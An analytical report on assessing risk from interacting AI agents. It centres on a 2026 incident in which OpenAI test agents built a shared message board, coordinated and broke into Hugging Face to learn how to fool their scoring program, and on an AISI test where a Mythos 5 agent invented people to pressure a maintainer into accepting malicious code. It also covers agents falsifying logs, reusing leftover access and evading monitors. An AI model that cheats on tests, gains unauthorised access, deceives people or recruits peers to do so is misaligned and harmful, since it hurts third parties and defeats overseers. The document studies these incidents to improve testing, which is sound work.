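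Applying these theorems requires measuring ε, which would be hard outside a simulation. The retailer could vary its forecasts at random and see how quotes change, but suppliers may take months to adjust. The data may also change in ways that don't show up in prices. Anderson points out that reports of agents forming swarms will almost certainly enter future training data, and that repeated incidents could make later models more likely to form them, though he doesn't expect a large effect from one incident.

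### How long an assessment lasts

Many effects of training elsewhere take time to arrive. If an assessment is set to expire before then, the assessor can treat that training as fixed, just as Ando and Simon could ignore the heat leaking between rooms for the first few hours.

Suppose a supplier records its negotiations for four weeks, spends two weeks training a new pricing agent on them and tests it for another two. If a retailer deploys its purchasing agent today, the first pricing agent trained on negotiations with it will be ready in eight weeks. An assessment covering the next six weeks must still allow for a new pricing agent, because the supplier may already be testing one trained on last month's negotiations with other buyers and could install it tomorrow. The assessor therefore needs to know the time until the next update, which can be much shorter than the time from data collection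 to deployment.

Claude Opus 4.8 followed Opus 4.7 after only six weeks, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, so an annual assessment could span eight such releases. Even a short assessment is likely to overlap an update if there are many counterparties. If each of forty suppliers updates its agent every six weeks, on dates unrelated to the others', the chance that a given week passes with no update is (5/6)⁴⁰, or about one in 1,500. If the suppliers share just five vendors, the chance rises to 40%, but each update then changes several suppliers' agents at once.

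If the rule were applied strictly, this retailer could almost never ignore training elsewhere. A more useful version would depend on how much harm the updates could add before the assessment expires. Suppose the purchasing agent's expected loss is $10,000 a year, updates arrive together every six weeks, and the first adds $1,000. The table compares a market that settles, where each further update adds half as much as the last, with one where each adds 10% more than the last.

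| Assessment lasts | Updates | Added yearly loss if effects halve | If effects grow by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 26 weeks | 4 | $1,875 | $4,641 |
| 52 weeks | 8 | $1,992 | $11,436 |
| 104 weeks | 17 | $2,000 | $40,545 |

If the retailer only needs to know that its loss is between $3,000 and $30,000, it can ignore the updates indefinitely in the first market. In the second, it has to reassess before the twelfth update, which comes after 72 weeks. The retailer could tell which market it is in from the first two updates if it could measure their effects accurately.

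Developers usually renew their assessments after particular events, not on fixed dates. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new risk analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This trigger would miss many changes in how agents treat each other. For example, Opus 4.8 negotiated very differently from Opus 4.7 but was less capable overall than Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed. (Anthropic analysed Opus 4.8's risks anyway.) The rule also wouldn't apply when another company releases a new model.

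A developer may also need to start assessing interactions between its AI systems before release. OpenAI's agents left their first note to each other on 12 May 2026, during training, and attacked Hugging Face in July. The main model responsible was never meant for public release, so an assessment scheduled to start at its release would not have taken place.

Some systems learn while they run, so there is no gap between updates. A pricing agent with a long-term memory can change its tactics after every deal, with no new version for the retailer to notice. These changes can also take time to have an effect. Margins at German petrol stations began to rise only about a year after competing sellers had all adopted pricing software. Because nobody knows the speed in advance, a fixed expiry date for the risk assessment is hard to justify. If its main suppliers agreed, the retailer could instead repeat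 the same few hundred practice negotiations with their agents every week. If the results clearly changed, the retailer would know that the assessment had expired, even if no vendor had announced an update.

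## What the attack on Hugging Face shows

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 left unusually detailed records of a large group of AI agents misbehaving together. It was not a planned experiment and had no control group, but the records give some idea of what each kind of risk model would have predicted and whether the agents caused each other to misbehave.

Two reports published on 26 August describe most of what happened. One is OpenAI's own technical account, and the other is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, reading the agents' messages and logs.

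### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a particular software vulnerability. OpenAI started tens of thousands of them in early July and intended each to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

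OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, the standing instructions to stay within bounds that OpenAI includes in its products, or the second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. Some could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow.

Many of the tasks were impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, some noticed that other agents were downloading software from the same internal store, and found that they could leave messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

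The attack was also pointless, because any of the agents could have passed the test by submitting the answer it already had. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed the scoring program would read their logs and fail them for getting the answer improperly, so they started looking for ways to fool it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check the logs for improper methods.

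### What a test of one agent would have predicted

A risk model of a single agent could have identified the hazard. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open some of the files it needed. It tried to reach the internet through the internal software store and failed. This was four days before any agent is known to have left a note asking others for help. On 13 May, an agent looking for a missing file searched Hugging Face with someone else's login token. OpenAI doesn't suggest that other agents encouraged either agent, so an assessor who knew about both cases could have listed unauthorised access to Hugging Face as a scenario.

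An assessor using the isolated model could even have predicted that a break-in was likely, by accounting for the number of agents. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there were 20,000 independent agents and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into an outside company. The chance of at least one doing so would be 86%, but the expected number would be only two, whereas about 700 agents took part in the attack.

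It is less clear whether one agent could have done as much damage. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to an instance of its research model, so one capable agent might have been enough. But in METR's account, one agent found the first opening and a different one took control of a server about eleven hours later, after hundreds of others had started working on the same problem.

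Some of what the agents did has no equivalent in a test of one agent. Agents that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the results. One agent arranged for details of the scoring program to reach the board after it had submitted its answer and shut down. A lone agent would gain nothing from either action, so people testing one agent would probably never observe such behaviour, and they could not predict it by extrapolating from what they did observe.

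An assessor who added corrections to the isolated model would have had to measure how strongly the agents affected each other, and the strength of those effects changed within hours. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one of them found a way into Hugging Face's servers on the morning of 11 July. The share then rose to over 90%, so a measurement made on 10 July would have been badly out of date a day later.

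The best evidence for modelling the whole group is that agents recreated the board after OpenAI erased it. An earlier board existed in June. Heavy use by agents caused the software store to fail on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced the store two days later, which erased the board. The people in charge of incident response didn't yet appreciate what the board was. Agents had started a new one by the afternoon of 8 July, less than a day after the first of the new runs that METR studied. A few hours later, an agent that didn't know about this board started another, which became the main one.

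Critch would call this a robust process, because it reached the same result whichever agent began it. A simpler possible explanation is that the research model's agents had learned to look for a board, because the model had trained while earlier boards existed.

Particular agents may have mattered more once the board was running. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. The eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators had all stopped by early 12 July, and the attack then slowed. But many other agents stopped at the same time, for reasons METR couldn't establish, so it is unclear whether the attack depended on its coordinators.

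OpenAI had evidence before the attack that its agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for example, staff traced a security alert to agents that were using the software store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop. The staff may have been considering only what each agent had done so far, which would help explain that decision. If their risk model had included what the agents might do together, the message board itself would have been a reason to stop the test.

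### Whether the agents changed each other

If the agents were already inclined to cheat before they made contact, testers could find and fix the fault in a single agent. But if contact made them behave worse, testing one agent alone would underestimate the problem.

The agents that reached the board were clearly a highly selected group. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there came from the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer. Most agents never used it. If OpenAI ran 20,000 agents, only 6% of them used it.

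Selection is a poorer explanation of what the agents did after they arrived. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Whatever inclined them to cheat was already present, but they had been working on other projects, and over 90% of them joined the attack soon after it began.

But this doesn't show that the other agents had persuaded them to do something they would otherwise have refused. They had also just learned from the board how to get into Hugging Face. An agent that found the same way in by itself might have used it just as readily. Contact between agents could therefore have increased the harm by giving them an opportunity to attack, without making them more willing to do so.

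The agents' written reasoning gives some support to this explanation. METR had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason each. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 as wanting task solutions or other agents' logs. It found that only 25 cited an assignment from another agent and 21 cited a wish to help other agents. However, contact with other agents had given some of them a reason to attack as well as the means, because the board had led them to believe, wrongly, that the scoring program would catch them.

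Some agents also clearly persuaded others. One agent had promised to take part in an experiment that would probably end its chances of success, then tried to postpone it. A second agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would help hundreds of others, and the first decided to go ahead. Another agent recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". If it had been alone, its task would still have been impossible, but it would have had no peers to copy.

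Contact with other agents sometimes restrained the agents too. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. At least one agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. But METR found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered it.

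These findings are less certain than they look. METR had over a thousand logs, many of them millions of words long, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Agents had also falsified some of the actions recorded in about 7% of the logs, though the only cases METR saw were small, obvious tests.

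### The comparison that would decide it

The logs can't settle the question because they cover only agents that used the board and don't show what those agents would have done without it.

To find out, testers could give the same model the same impossible tasks, budgets and reduced safeguards in a sealed environment, with an imitation company to attack. One group of agents would have no contact with each other, a second would share a live message board, and a third would work alone but find a file containing the technical information that the board would have supplied. The table shows how many agents in each group would be expected to try to break in if only one explanation were true.

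| | Cheats found each other | Other agents persuaded them | The board gave them an opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Many | Few | Few |
| Alone, with the file | Many | Few | Many |
| Live message board | Many | Many | Many |

All three explanations are probably true to some extent. If 30% of the agents tried to break in when alone, 80% with the file and 90% with the board, testers could reproduce most of the danger with one agent and a well-chosen file. If the figures were 30%, 35% and 90%, they would need to test the whole group and repeat the experiment with many separate boards, since 1,200 agents that read each other's messages are closer to one observation than to 1,200.

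Outsiders can't run this experiment on the research model, which mattered most. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and METR couldn't query it. Testers could use GPT-5.6 Sol instead, but only about one in twenty of the attacking agents ran on that model.

OpenAI could make a weaker comparison without running new agents. It could take agents that had the same impossible tasks and budgets but never found the board, and count how many tried to break into outside systems. The agents that found the board may have been more persistent to begin with, so this method would probably exaggerate the effect of contact. A small difference between the two groups would therefore be good evidence that contact mattered little.

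The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants outside investigators of the worst cases to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. METR itself had less freedom than this at OpenAI, which set the dates it could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the same access and independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board, and suggested that the law might have to require this.

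### Accounts left for the next agent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

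| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These results give more support to testing agents one at a time. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it acted without encouragement from any other agent.

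Impossible tasks explain only some of the misbehaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

Some of the 122 runs affected later ones. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs, but this may overstate how often it would do so in isolation, because some agents had help from earlier ones. To measure that rate, AISI would have to remove everything one agent left behind, including anything on the public internet, before starting the next.

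Something similar happened at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator access. The two groups didn't need to exchange messages. Running agents at different times isolates them only if nothing carries over from one run to the next.

### Whether a test says anything about ordinary use

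One could reasonably object that all this happened under unusual conditions. The agents had impossible hacking tasks, very large budgets and few safeguards, and most ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. AISI also tested under conditions that aren't available to the public, and it sees no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

OpenAI has some evidence for this objection. In preliminary experiments after the attack, running its models with the instructions and software of its products could reduce their tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each log that OpenAI tested.

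This is a strong reason not to apply the rates from July to customers' agents. But making each agent a hundred times less likely to try to break in may not reduce harm a hundredfold. If companies run a hundred times as many agents, just as many will try. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the agents in its new experiments could contact each other. If its products' instructions make agents less willing to join others as well as less willing to start, a board might never grow, and the reduction for the group could be much greater than a hundredfold. If the instructions only make agents less willing to start, one agent might still draw in many others.

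Some of the conditions were less unusual. The agent that tried to get out on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet that linked to online files, which it couldn't open without internet access. That could easily happen in an office. Agents at work also share documents and codebases, where they can leave each other notes as easily as OpenAI's agents did in the software store. The difference is that ordinary users' agents are rarely left to keep trying, unwatched for days, with a task they can't finish.

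Anderson discusses the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025 alongside these two incidents. People deliberately organised the agents in that campaign, so it shows that groups of agents can do harm outside tests, but not that such groups form by themselves outside tests.

Hugging Face is a real company outside the test, with real private data, and the maintainer whom the Mythos 5 agent tried to deceive was a real person. Agents can therefore do real harm while being tested, whether or not their behaviour predicts anything about a developer's products.

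Both organisations have changed how they test. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access. It is also introducing checks that each task is solvable and monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. OpenAI has restricted its test agents' network access and extended the automated monitoring of their written reasoning. It says its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

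Most of these measures would work even if every agent ran alone, but OpenAI also plans two that concern groups of agents. It will treat unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs as a reason to escalate, and it will train and test its models on how they deal with messages from agents they can't verify. Those message tests could include the missing comparison if OpenAI also ran the same agents without messages.
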